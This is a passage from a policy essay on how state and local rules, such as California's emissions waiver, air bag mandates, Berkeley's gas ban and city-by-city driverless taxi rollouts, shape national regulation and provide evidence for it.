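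States can also gain from making others follow their rules. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* argues that heavily developed states were already moving towards regulating air pollution in the late twentieth century, and that federal minimum standards gave them a competitive advantage over less developed, cleaner states. On this view, the places that demand a strict national rule are those that expect to bear the cost anyway. This can be true alongside defensive preemption, because a state's officials and its car makers can want a national rule for different reasons.

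Neither kind of demand guarantees a law. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass climate legislation soon, probably with a market in emission permits, because state climate laws had led both industry and environmentalists to seek a federal law. Congress never created that market. The theory of competing states explains this failure better, because such a law would have hurt most states in the short and medium term, and their senators could block it.

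### California's exemption

Vehicle emissions are the best-documented case of firms seeking a national rule because of local ones. California began regulating them in response to smog in Los Angeles, almost a decade before the federal government did. In 1965 Congress authorised national standards, largely on the advice of a federal health official, James Quigley. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), Quigley told senators that if you were a car maker trying to satisfy Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania separately, you "would go out of your mind".

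The 1965 law did not stop states from setting their own standards. By 1967 California had done so and several other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard, and Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle* describes how Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, proposed a waiver that would let the state set its own emissions rules. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat and an ally of the car makers, proposed an amendment to make the federal rules override the state's. A House committee removed the waiver, but California's members of both parties united against the change, and the full House restored it by a large margin.

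The law offered a waiver to any state that had adopted emission standards, other than for crankcases, before 30 March 1966. Only California had, though the law did not name it. Setting the deadline in the past rewarded the state that had acted first and prevented a rush like the one North Carolina set off when it gave its towns three months to pass smoking rules.

Supporters of the exemption presented California as a place to test new controls for the benefit of the whole country. The compromise left car makers with at most two sets of standards instead of fifty. Other states gained much less. *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, a law review article published soon afterwards, criticized the ban for severely restricting their power to deal with an urgent problem.

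Congress gave states back some of that power in 1977, when many were missing federal deadlines for clean air. They could now adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. Car makers did not have to design anything new, since they were already building cars for California. In 1990 Congress made explicit that no state could force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle".

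California's standards became much more influential because other states could copy them. By 2019 about a dozen states followed them, together accounting for roughly a third of American car sales. Stanford reports that manufacturers treated California's rules as the national standard in practice. That July, while the federal government was planning to weaken its own limits, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on limits slightly looser than the state's existing ones. In return, they would have to meet only one standard. They apparently preferred a fairly strict rule they could plan around to a weaker one that might not last.

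### Catalytic converters, in California first

The federal government made deliberate use of California in 1973. In 1970, Congress had ordered car makers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from 1975 models by at least 90% from 1970 levels. Ordinary engines generally needed a catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, to meet this limit, and manufacturers said the converters would not be ready in time. William Ruckelshaus, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused them a one-year delay in 1972. An appeals court told him to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one.

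In his second decision, in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), EPA Administrator Ruckelshaus weighed three options: require catalytic converters on practically every 1975 car, require none and wait a year, or require them on some cars so that every manufacturer gained experience making them. He chose the third, starting with all new passenger cars sold in California, where buyers bought about 10% of the country's new cars.

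| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim 1975 limit outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim 1975 limit in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original national limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

California had asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams. Ruckelshaus refused to approve it and set a federal limit of 9 grams for cars shipped to the state, so that manufacturers would have to fit converters. California was therefore partly a pioneer and partly a pilot site chosen by the federal government.

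He worried most that if every manufacturer fitted converters to every model at once, a parts shortage or an assembly fault could stop factories across the country. Ford and General Motors had proposed starting in California, and he required them to do so. California already had officials who could enforce separate standards, and its large cities were far from other states. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, also sold an unusually large number of cars there, so their cleaner engines would be compared with the converters early on.

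These advantages made California unrepresentative, but that mattered less than in the Opower or Wilmington trials. Ruckelshaus mainly wanted manufacturers to learn how to mass-produce converters, and they would learn much the same thing wherever the cars were sold.

Time magazine reported that the decision had annoyed both sides about equally. Henry Ford II said his company would look for ways to soften the limits, while Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate, called it a capitulation to the industry. Before the decision, Nader had warned in *The California Emission Experiment* that a delay would force cities such as Chicago and New York to consider measures like petrol rationing to clean up their air. His objection applies to many pilots, because places outside the pilot still have the problem.

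Ruckelshaus expected manufacturers to need converters on only about 10% of the 1975 cars they sold outside California. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record, General Motors said in 1973 that fitting converters to its 1975 models was out of the question, but it soon had them on 85% of its cars. The converters met the interim limits easily and let engineers tune engines to use less fuel. The fuel savings more than made up for the cost of the converters.

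Having to equip every car for California probably made it worthwhile for General Motors to build converter production lines, and the fuel savings were a reason to fit converters to other cars too. The company can't have been responding to California drivers' satisfaction with their converters, because the 1975 models went on sale there and elsewhere at about the same time. A local requirement can therefore spread a technology by changing a manufacturer's costs, before there is any evidence from users.

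The industry's cost forecasts had also been too high. Engineers predicted that converters could add $860 to the price and running costs of a 1976 car. Stanford cites a later review of eight cost analyses, which put the price increase at no more than half that. But the manufacturers were right that they needed more time, and they met the full limits a few years later than Congress ordered.

### The attack on California's powers

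California's exemption has always depended on whether the federal government grants waivers. The first Trump administration withdrew one in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions in which Congress cancelled waivers. The best-known of these waivers had allowed the state to require that all new cars sold there from 2035 be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids. The other two covered heavy trucks.

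Congress used a law that lets it cancel recent federal regulations by a simple majority, without the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both concluded that the waivers were not regulations of this kind. California and ten other states sued. The resolutions left the exemption in the Clean Air Act, but the law Congress used bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorises it.

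In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Schilling and Revelle (2026), in *EPA's Retreat On GHGs Reshapes Preemption Debate*, describe the repeal as the first step in dismantling federal greenhouse gas rules.

It also raised the question of whether states can regulate greenhouse gases from cars if the EPA doesn't, which car makers might have preferred to avoid. Congress banned state standards in 1967 so that a national standard could replace them. If the EPA no longer regulates these gases, the ban may mean that nobody does. A state could argue instead that a law that doesn't cover greenhouse gases can't displace state rules about them. The law firm Holland & Hart notes that courts start by presuming that state law isn't displaced, particularly in fields that states have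 traditionally regulated. But the 1967 ban is explicit and covers any standard relating to emissions from new vehicles, so a state would have difficulty winning this argument.

Adler (2026) argues in a brief to the Supreme Court that Congress meant to supplement state pollution control, and that federal environmental law rarely preempts state law. The brief concerns lawsuits seeking compensation for climate damage, not vehicle standards, which are one of the areas where Congress did choose preemption.

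### How much experiment each form of preemption leaves

The Heritage Foundation's *Between State Police Power and Federal Preemption* distinguishes three ways federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it does. In conflict preemption, the two laws are inconsistent or the state law obstructs the federal one. In field preemption, federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. Courts use these categories to decide whether preemption has occurred, but how much room the states have left matters more for later experiments.

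| Form | What states may still do | American example | Versions a manufacturer may face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preemption | Nothing of their own | Emissions from new locomotives | 1 |
| Floor preemption | Set stricter rules | Pollution from factories | Up to 50 |
| One exempt state | California only | Emissions from small garden engines | 2 |
| One exempt state that others may copy | Follow California or the federal rule | Emissions from new cars | 2 |

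Full preemption gives manufacturers the most certainty but stops states from producing any new evidence. Burger (2011) makes this objection to federal ceilings on climate policy, because local governments had led during decades of federal inaction. A mistake in the national rule is also harder to notice if no state can try anything else. States can still pressure Congress by passing bills that signal their resistance, recruit other states and present a united position, as many have done to change the federal rules on daylight-saving time (LeClercq, 2025). These bills show what legislators want without testing how the policy would work.

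Floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the national one, allows the most experimentation. It suits factories and power stations because each is in a single state and has to meet only that state's rules. A car maker sells the same model in every state, so 50 different standards could require 50 versions. This is probably why Congress let states set stricter limits for factories but not for cars.

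Exempting a single state lets some experimentation continue at a modest cost to manufacturers, but all the evidence then comes from that state. Congress exempted California partly because its smog was unusually bad, and a rule that is worth its cost in Los Angeles may not be worth it in Montana. The exemption therefore provides better evidence about whether a technology can be built than about whether every state should require it. It also gives opponents a single target, and in 2025 Congress voted to overturn three of California's vehicle emissions waivers.

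Letting other states copy the exempt state's rule partly solves this problem. Their decisions show whether the rule appeals to states with different air quality and politics. Because the copies are identical, their results are also easier to compare than those of rules that each state designs for itself. Since 2003, Congress has allowed California to set its own standards for small garden engines but has forbidden other states to copy them, so there is no such evidence for these engines.

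### Berkeley's gas ban

Local rules can also provoke higher levels of government into banning such rules. In July 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas connections in most new buildings, so that owners would heat and cook with electricity. Dozens of other California cities soon adopted similar rules, and in 2023 New York passed a law to phase out gas in most new buildings statewide.

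Many other states did the opposite and prohibited their cities from banning gas. Arizona did so in February 2020, seven months after Berkeley's vote, although none of its cities had banned gas. By 2023 more than 20 states had passed similar laws, with support from gas utilities. Most of these states were run by Republicans, and few of their cities would have banned gas anyway, so the laws may have prevented fewer bans than their number suggests.

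Shipan and Volden's model would miss this reaction. It measures local activity by the share of a state's own population under a local rule, and in Arizona that share was zero. It also counts only state laws that go in the same direction as the local ones, so it would record Arizona as a state where nothing had happened. The gas industry had learned from Berkeley before Arizona's cities could, and it needed to persuade only one legislature in each state.

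The California Restaurant Association sued over Berkeley's own gas ban, and in April 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a national law on the energy efficiency of appliances expressly preempted it. The city agreed to repeal the ban the following year. Congress had passed the appliance law in 1975, long before any city thought of banning gas. A national rule can therefore block local experiments that lawmakers did not have in mind when they passed it.

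## When manufacturers control the demonstration: air bags

California's emission limits pushed car makers to produce catalytic converters, and within a couple of years millions of Americans were driving cars that had one. The same companies were developing air bags in the same years, but no state required them, so a few manufacturers decided how many people would own one, what it would cost and whether dealers would mention it. These manufacturers also produced much of the evidence that the government used in deciding on a mandate.

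Few Americans wore seat belts, so in 1969 the federal road safety agency first proposed requiring new cars to have passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The law required the agency to set performance standards and leave the choice of technology to manufacturers. They could use air bags or automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes, but for most of the 1970s both sides assumed that the rule meant air bags.

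In *Safety Sells*, Albaum (2005) reconstructs the dispute from company letters, court records and White House files. He was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags, and he doesn't claim to be neutral.

### From a million cars to ten thousand

In 1970 General Motors told the government that all its cars would have air bags by 1975, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 background paper for Congress. The company built 1,000 air-bag Chevrolets for the 1973 model year and planned 100,000 cars for 1974 and a million for 1975. In June 1973 its president, Edward Cole, suspended those plans. A court had rejected the government's crash-test dummy as too loosely specified, and the rules for its replacement were not final. The government then met GM's objections, and Cole offered 50,000 cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. GM sold 10,243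 air-bag cars in the 1974 to 1976 model years, then stopped, saying that customers did not want them.

Demand does seem to have been weak. GM offered air bags only on large cars, and the oil embargo of October 1973 sent buyers towards small ones. When the company surveyed 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles, 68% were at least somewhat aware of the option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. About a third said they would have a great deal of interest at $100, but only 1% at $300.

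However, GM had done little to create demand. Albert Karr, a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried to buy an air-bag car in 1976, found that many dealers knew little about the option and often talked customers out of it. Cole, by then retired, told him the company had not tried to make people want it. A later GM president, E.M. Estes, said on television in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" air bags. Consultants who studied the episode for the government blamed uncommitted dealers and customers' unanswered worries, but found no lack of commitment in the company itself. GM said it lost $250 on every air-bag system it sold, so it had little reason to advertise them, whatever its intentions.

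The results of market research depended a good deal on who did it. In 1971 GM showed 630 recent car buyers films of air bags and automatic belts in action, and about half preferred air bags. GM did not publish this result for years. Chrysler did publish its 1972 survey of 270 couples, in which 3% preferred air bags. Chrysler had given the couples a statement that listed many disadvantages of air bags and few of seat belts.

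### The interlock backlash

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules, especially air bags. Nixon had his staff order the transportation secretary, John Volpe, to stop the air bag requirement. Volpe objected strongly, and after talks with the manufacturers his department postponed it. Until it took effect, manufacturers could instead fit an interlock, which kept the car from starting unless the people in front had fastened their belts. Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested the interlock.

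The interlock went into new cars across the country in the autumn of 1973 without first being tried out on the public. The agency cited no research on whether it would work, because none existed. GM, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat had asked the agency to drop it, worried that it would be unreliable and annoy their customers.

The interlock did make more people buckle up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, observed 44% of city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 8% in cars that had only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated it. By mid-October 1973 the agency had received more than 400 letters about it, about 98% of them hostile. Owners disabled the device, often with help from their garage, and newspapers printed stories of people stranded by faulty ones.

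In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 for an amendment against the seat belt interlock requirement. The final law, signed that October, banned the requirement. It also required the Department of Transportation to hold public hearings before mandating any restraint other than seat belts, and gave Congress 60 days to veto such a rule.

Public opinion of the seat-belt interlock worsened once people had to use it, whereas opinion of Stockholm's congestion charge improved with experience. Stockholm drivers could see emptier roads, but the interlock was a nuisance on every trip and useful only in a crash. A trial on a few thousand cars would probably have revealed most of this before the interlock was imposed nationwide. The backlash also set back air bags, even though they require no action from the driver.

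### Coleman's half-million cars

William Coleman, transportation secretary under President Ford, took over the decision in 1976. In a notice for a public hearing that August, the Department of Transportation (1976) set out five options. It could keep the existing rule, which seat belts satisfied, press the states to require belt use, run a field test of passive restraints, require them in every car, or require manufacturers to offer them on some models. The department thought a field test would cost $50–150 million and could delay the benefits by up to five years.

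Coleman announced his decision in December, a month after Ford lost the election. He was convinced that air bags worked and that manufacturers could make them at a reasonable cost. He expected air bags in every car to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But he believed that most Americans would reject them and that Congress would then veto the rule, after the industry had spent $600 million. He therefore chose a demonstration, mainly to persuade the public and secondarily to collect data.

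He asked for 500,000 cars over two years. In January 1977, two days before the administration left office, Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with an air bag for the driver, and Mercedes-Benz agreed to build 2,250. GM agreed to have the capacity to build 300,000 air-bag cars, most of them with bags for front passengers as well. Volkswagen would supply cars with automatic belts.

The agreements addressed some of the problems of 1974–76. Ford and GM accepted low prices of $50 for a driver's air bag and $100 for a full front system. Ford would spend $2 million on promotion and GM between $5 million and $15 million. But GM had promised production capacity, not sales. The manufacturers also insisted on a clause that let them withdraw if the department proposed a new passive restraint rule, so proposing one could end the demonstration.

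Ralph Nader had warned Coleman that delay would condemn hundreds of thousands of people to death or serious injury. Coleman estimated that air bags in every car, with a fifth of people also wearing lap belts, would save 12,100 lives a year, 9,100 more than the 3,000 saved by seat belts at the rate people then wore them. Americans replaced about a tenth of their cars annually, so by these figures each model year without air bags would lead to about 910 more deaths a year for ten years, or 9,100 in all.

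These estimates were much too high. In 1977 the agency thought an air bag alone would prevent 40% of deaths, but later federal studies of real crashes found a reduction of roughly 12% for drivers. Even if air bags saved only a third as many lives as estimated, a year's delay would have led to about 3,000 more deaths.

Coleman's choice could still have been right if an immediate mandate was likely enough to fail. Suppose a demonstration would delay air bags by four years and then make a mandate certain, while a veto by Congress would delay them by ten. The expected delay from an immediate mandate is the chance of a veto times ten years, so the demonstration is better only if that chance is above 40%. At 30%, for example, the immediate mandate has an expected delay of three years, one year less than the demonstration.

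The new secretary, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in June 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and reaching all cars by 1984. He argued that people had resented the interlock because it forced them to do something, which a passive restraint would not. A motion to veto the rule failed in the Senate by 65 votes to 31, and the House never voted on one. Coleman had probably overestimated the risk that Congress would block a mandate, although it might have treated a rule from a defeated administration differently.

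Adams asked the companies to continue the demonstration anyway. Henry Ford II refused, saying the department had already decided the matter. Ford and GM announced other plans to sell passive restraints as options before the deadline, but *The Bag and the Belt* describes manufacturers repeatedly promising air-bag cars when a rule seemed likely and cutting back when it seemed less likely.

### A rule cancelled, restored and made conditional

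Manufacturers could also choose how to comply with Adams's rule. They decided to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave detached. In October 1981 the Reagan administration rescinded the rule, arguing that people might detach the belts and the country would then spend about $1 billion a year for very little. The industry had given the government this reason by choosing the least effective way to comply.

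State Farm and other insurers challenged the decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, that the agency had acted arbitrarily. The court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring air bags. It sent the question back to the department rather than ordering anyone to install them, so the department could have rescinded the rule again with better reasons.

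Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole produced a compromise in July 1984. Manufacturers had to fit automatic protection to 10% of their 1987 models and to all cars by the 1990 model year. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions, including a fine of at least $25.

Dole had in practice written a pressure-valve effect into a national rule, since enough state seat belt laws would cancel the rule. Car makers therefore had a strong reason to want these laws, and they paid for a large lobbying campaign. New York passed the first in the summer of 1984, and most states had followed by the end of the decade. But too many of the laws fell short of the federal conditions, some by design, so the requirement survived.

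The campaign still greatly improved safety. The share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from about 14% in 1984 to around half in 1990. Hardly any cars had air bags in those years, so the belt laws almost certainly saved more lives in the 1980s than air bags did.

### Why manufacturers changed their minds

Large customers helped restart air-bag production. In the mid-1980s the federal government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver air bags for its fleet, and insurers bought air-bag cars for theirs, as Allstate had in the 1970s. A fleet order guarantees the manufacturer some sales that don't depend on dealers. Mercedes-Benz was also selling cars with driver air bags in the United States, to buyers rich enough not to worry much about the price.

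Dole's rule changed the cost comparison for ordinary cars. In 1976 the Department of Transportation had estimated that manual lap and shoulder belts cost $60 per car, automatic belts $90 and a driver air bag $110. Without a rule, a manufacturer could save $50 by choosing manual belts over an air bag. Under the rule, manual belts alone were not enough, and choosing automatic belts instead of an air bag saved only $20. Air bags cost several times as much by the late 1980s, but the rule still narrowed the gap. The department also gave manufacturers extra credit for air bags during the phase-in, and in 1987 it let cars with a driver air bag keep manual belts on the passenger side for several more years.

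Many drivers disliked automatic belts, and buyers thought air bags were safer. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver air bags standard on all the cars it built in the United States. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had complained about air bags to Nixon 17 years earlier. Chrysler advertised the air bags heavily, and other companies followed.

In 1991 Congress required air bags for both the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. Most manufacturers were already moving toward installing them, at least for drivers. The law mattered more for the passenger side and for the cheapest models, where competition alone might have taken longer to make air bags standard.

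Air bags also spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe. Albaum attributes their success there to customers who had heard about good results in the United States. That would be a much stronger demonstration effect on buyers than GM achieved with its 10,000 cars.

### What 89 deployments could not show

By June 1976, about 12,000 cars with air bags had travelled some 240 million miles, and the government had documented 89 crashes in which the bags inflated. If GM had sold a million air-bag cars and each had been driven as far on average, there would have been about 7,400 such crashes. GM then cited the shortage of field data as a reason not to require air bags, although the main reason for the shortage was that GM had sold so few cars with them.

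There were so few crashes that analysts could reach almost any conclusion. In April 1976 a government statistician calculated that the four deaths in these crashes were more than one would expect if air bags were as effective as the agency believed. The agency did not release his study for several years. In 1977 the department counted 38 moderate or worse injuries in air-bag cars where it would have expected 91 without air bags, which implies that they prevented 58% of such injuries. That result was not statistically significant either. GM had a panel of its own engineers compare injuries in similar crashes. They concluded that air bags with lap belts protected people no better than seat belts did at the low rate of use at the time.

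Data from more crashes in the same cars would not have solved two other problems. Nearly all the air-bag cars were large, and a large car has more room to inflate a bag and slow a person down. Their buyers had also chosen and paid for a safety device, so they may have driven more carefully than other people, which would create the same kind of bias among drivers that site selection creates among towns.

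There was far more data on automatic belts, but it had much the same problem. By early 1981 Volkswagen had produced 400,000 Rabbits with them, and these cars had 0.78 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a national average of 2.4. But owners of Rabbits with ordinary belts wore them 34% of the time, two or three times as often as the average driver. The Rabbit's automatic belts also came with an interlock, which Congress had forbidden the government to require. A national mandate would therefore have given a weaker version of the system to drivers less inclined to use it.

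### The danger to children

The worst failure of air bags involved children and small adults. A bag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, and it can kill someone who is leaning against it. Federal investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the passengers killed were children, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats. Small women who sat close to the steering wheel were also at risk.

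Researchers had known about this danger for about 20 years. At a conference in May 1972, Lawrence Patrick and Gerald Nyquist reported experiments, sponsored by GM, in which they inflated air bags against baboons tied in positions an unrestrained child might take. The force of the inflating bag could cause serious injury or death. At the same conference, GM engineers reported good results with dummies representing three-year-olds. They had varied the speed of inflation, used a porous fabric and made the bag unroll from low on the instrument panel.

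Supporters of air bags mostly treated the problem as small or solved. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found only 123, or 2.7%, in positions where an inflating bag would hit them early. Even that small share would amount to many children once every car had air bags. For every 100,000 children in cars whose air bags went off, about 2,700 would be in those positions.

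Coleman's department wrote in 1976 that neither laboratory tests nor road experience showed a significant risk to badly positioned occupants. *The Bag and the Belt* came to a similar conclusion in 1982, though it acknowledged that there might be isolated incidents. The road experience could not support so much confidence. Few of the 89 crashes can have involved a child, but even if there had been a child in the front seat in every crash and the air bag had killed none of these children, the true risk of death could still have been about 3%.

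One of the four deaths in those crashes should perhaps have worried people more. Emergency braking threw an unrestrained six-week-old baby into the dashboard before the collision, and the department blamed the death on the braking, probably correctly. But the case also showed that an unrestrained child could be against the dashboard when the air bag inflated.

The fleets of the 1980s could not have revealed the danger to children either, because the Tempos had air bags only for the driver and mostly carried government employees. In the 1970s, hardly anyone could have seen what an air bag would do to a rear-facing infant seat in ordinary use, since only 7% of the children in a companion survey were properly restrained.

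The federal crash test made air bags more dangerous by requiring cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at 30 miles an hour, which called for a forceful bag. This made sense when five people in six did not wear belts, but the test had not changed by the 1990s, when most drivers did. In 1997 the agency allowed less powerful air bags, and it later required tests with dummies representing children and small women. Deaths caused by air bags fell sharply over this period.

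The government estimates that frontal air bags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so the child deaths they caused do not show that requiring them was a mistake. If GM had sold a million cars with air bags in the 1970s, most with bags on the passenger side, the danger to children might have been discovered two decades earlier. But air bags might also have seemed safer for children than later ones would be, because GM had designed its passenger bag with children in mind and later manufacturers were free to use harsher ones.

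### What put air bags in every car

The GM cars of 1974–76 did little to persuade the public, but they gave officials some evidence that air bags worked outside the laboratory. Adams used that evidence to defend his rule in 1977, and without it the rule would have been easier to overturn in court. The fleets and luxury cars of the 1980s probably did more than the GM cars to persuade manufacturers.

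The Supreme Court's decision was nearly indispensable, because GM had given up its air bag programme as uneconomic in 1982 and, after the rescission, no federal requirement forced it to reconsider. But the court only kept the question open, and Dole's rule would have allowed every manufacturer to use automatic belts indefinitely.

Competition best explains why air bags won, but the rule had first removed the cheapest alternative. Manufacturers had been free to compete on air bags since the early 1970s and had mostly competed on other things. Air bags later spread abroad through the market, without a mandate, once American factories were producing them in large numbers and drivers had heard of people who survived because of them.

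State belt laws nearly ended the federal requirement before it covered every car, and would have done so if a few more large states had passed qualifying laws. They may also have made the requirement possible, because Dole could present her rule as a choice for the states, which must have been easier to defend in the Reagan administration than a plain mandate.

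## Driverless taxis, introduced city by city

In the 1970s General Motors decided how many Americans could buy a car with an air bag. Fifty years later, its subsidiary Cruise and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo were choosing which cities would get driverless taxis. People who disliked air bags could buy a car without one, but people in San Francisco had to share their streets with the taxis.

Driverless taxis are the use of AI that most resembles a local pilot. A few companies run them in specific cities, where residents can watch how the cars behave and people who never ride in one still share the streets with them. Most of the services are early commercial deployments, though, and the companies chose the sites.

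### Who gives permission in California

A company needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell driverless rides in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car can use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means general use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services, decides whether the company can carry passengers and charge them.

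Mishra (2026) reports that rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase with ordinary cars and 500,000 with heavy trucks. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the CPUC's robotaxi requirements still apply separately. Fifty thousand miles is enough to find common faults, but a dangerous fault that appears once in 5 million miles on average would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in that distance.

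San Francisco has very little say over driverless taxis. In *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco*, a presentation to a local advisory committee, Velez (2023), a planner at the county transportation authority, listed local government as having "no authority over AVs specifically", only its usual powers over street space and congestion policy. Velez also pointed out a gap between federal and state regulation, because federal regulators deal with vehicle equipment and the state deals with drivers, but in a driverless car the equipment does the driving.

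City officials could still collect evidence. By September 2023 they had logged more than 600 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with traffic, public transport or emergency services, for example by blocking fire engines or driving over hoses in use. By then, Cruise and Waymo had driven about 4 million miles in the city without a driver, less than human drivers together cover there in a day. Velez gave no similar count for human drivers, so it is hard to say how much worse the taxis were.

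The heads of the city's transport agencies, fire department and planning department opposed a rapid expansion, according to The Jakarta Post (2023). The city wanted the companies to expand in stages, with each stage depending on how well the previous one had gone. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC instead let both companies sell rides throughout San Francisco, at all hours and with no limit on their fleets. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

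The city has more control where it owns the land. San Francisco International Airport let Waymo in gradually, starting with a pilot in September 2025. In January 2026 it began allowing rides for selected passengers, which it announced as the pilot's final phase (SFO, 2026). The city had wanted a similar staged expansion on its streets.

### The collision that ended Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

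Cruise reported the collision but did not mention the dragging in its early communications with some regulators. The next day it intended to show several groups of officials the full video, but poor connections prevented this in some meetings. The DMV said it had seen only part of the footage and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Luu's summary of a law firm's report on the affair lists this among the DMV's main complaints.

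On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing its power to act against an unreasonable risk to public safety (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the law firm Cruise had hired later found no intent to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" mentality. Even so, some regulators had lacked the most important fact about the crash.

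Cruise paused its driverless services in every city and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). The company also cut about a quarter of its workforce. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000 to avoid prosecution. The following month General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the collision may only have hastened the decision.

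Waymo kept its permits. Because California licenses each company separately, it could punish Cruise without halting driverless taxis altogether. Waymo then had almost no competition in San Francisco.

San Francisco complained in 2023 that driverless cars were committing traffic violations and blocking fire engines, and the state eventually gave the city some of what it had asked for. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, police can cite a company for its cars' moving violations, and local officials can keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The city had no power to make such rules itself, but its experience helped to produce them for all of California.

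### Fourteen cities

Waymo opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By January 2026 they had reached nearly 500,000.

In September 2026, Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. This brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) or 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), depending on the source. Waymo does not disclose how many vehicles it has in each place, so any national fleet total is an estimate.

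California's figures are better because the CPUC requires companies to report their rides. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its highest monthly total in the state. But Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles it drove carried no passenger. At that rate, a five-mile ride involves almost ten miles of driving. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so not all of the empty driving is additional traffic.

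### Opinion in San Francisco and elsewhere

Support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose by half in less than two years. GrowSF, a local political group, asked San Francisco voters whether they supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers on the city's roads. In September 2023, 44% supported this and 51% opposed it. By July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it (GrowSF, *Autonomous Vehicle Support*, 2025).

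GrowSF reports both results under the same question, and the same polling firm surveyed different samples of the same population. The samples had 458 and 802 voters, which gives the 23-point rise a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, GrowSF openly favours driverless cars and announced the second result in an article called *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). Its published results for July 2026 contain no question on the subject, so the series ends a year earlier.

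The dates in GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) show that the first poll took place two weeks before the Cruise collision, so anger about the collision can't explain the low starting point. But Cruise was no longer operating in San Francisco by the second poll, and "driverless vehicles" there then meant mostly Waymo. Some voters may have disliked Cruise all along and answered the second poll differently without changing their minds about Waymo.

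Voters seemed less enthusiastic in a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll that offered a middle option. Of the 1,077 registered voters surveyed, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed emotions, according to the Chronicle article, which Mass Transit republished. Support has not necessarily fallen from 67%, because someone with mixed feelings about the cars can still want the city to allow them. Among moderates, 54% were positive, compared with 25% of progressives.

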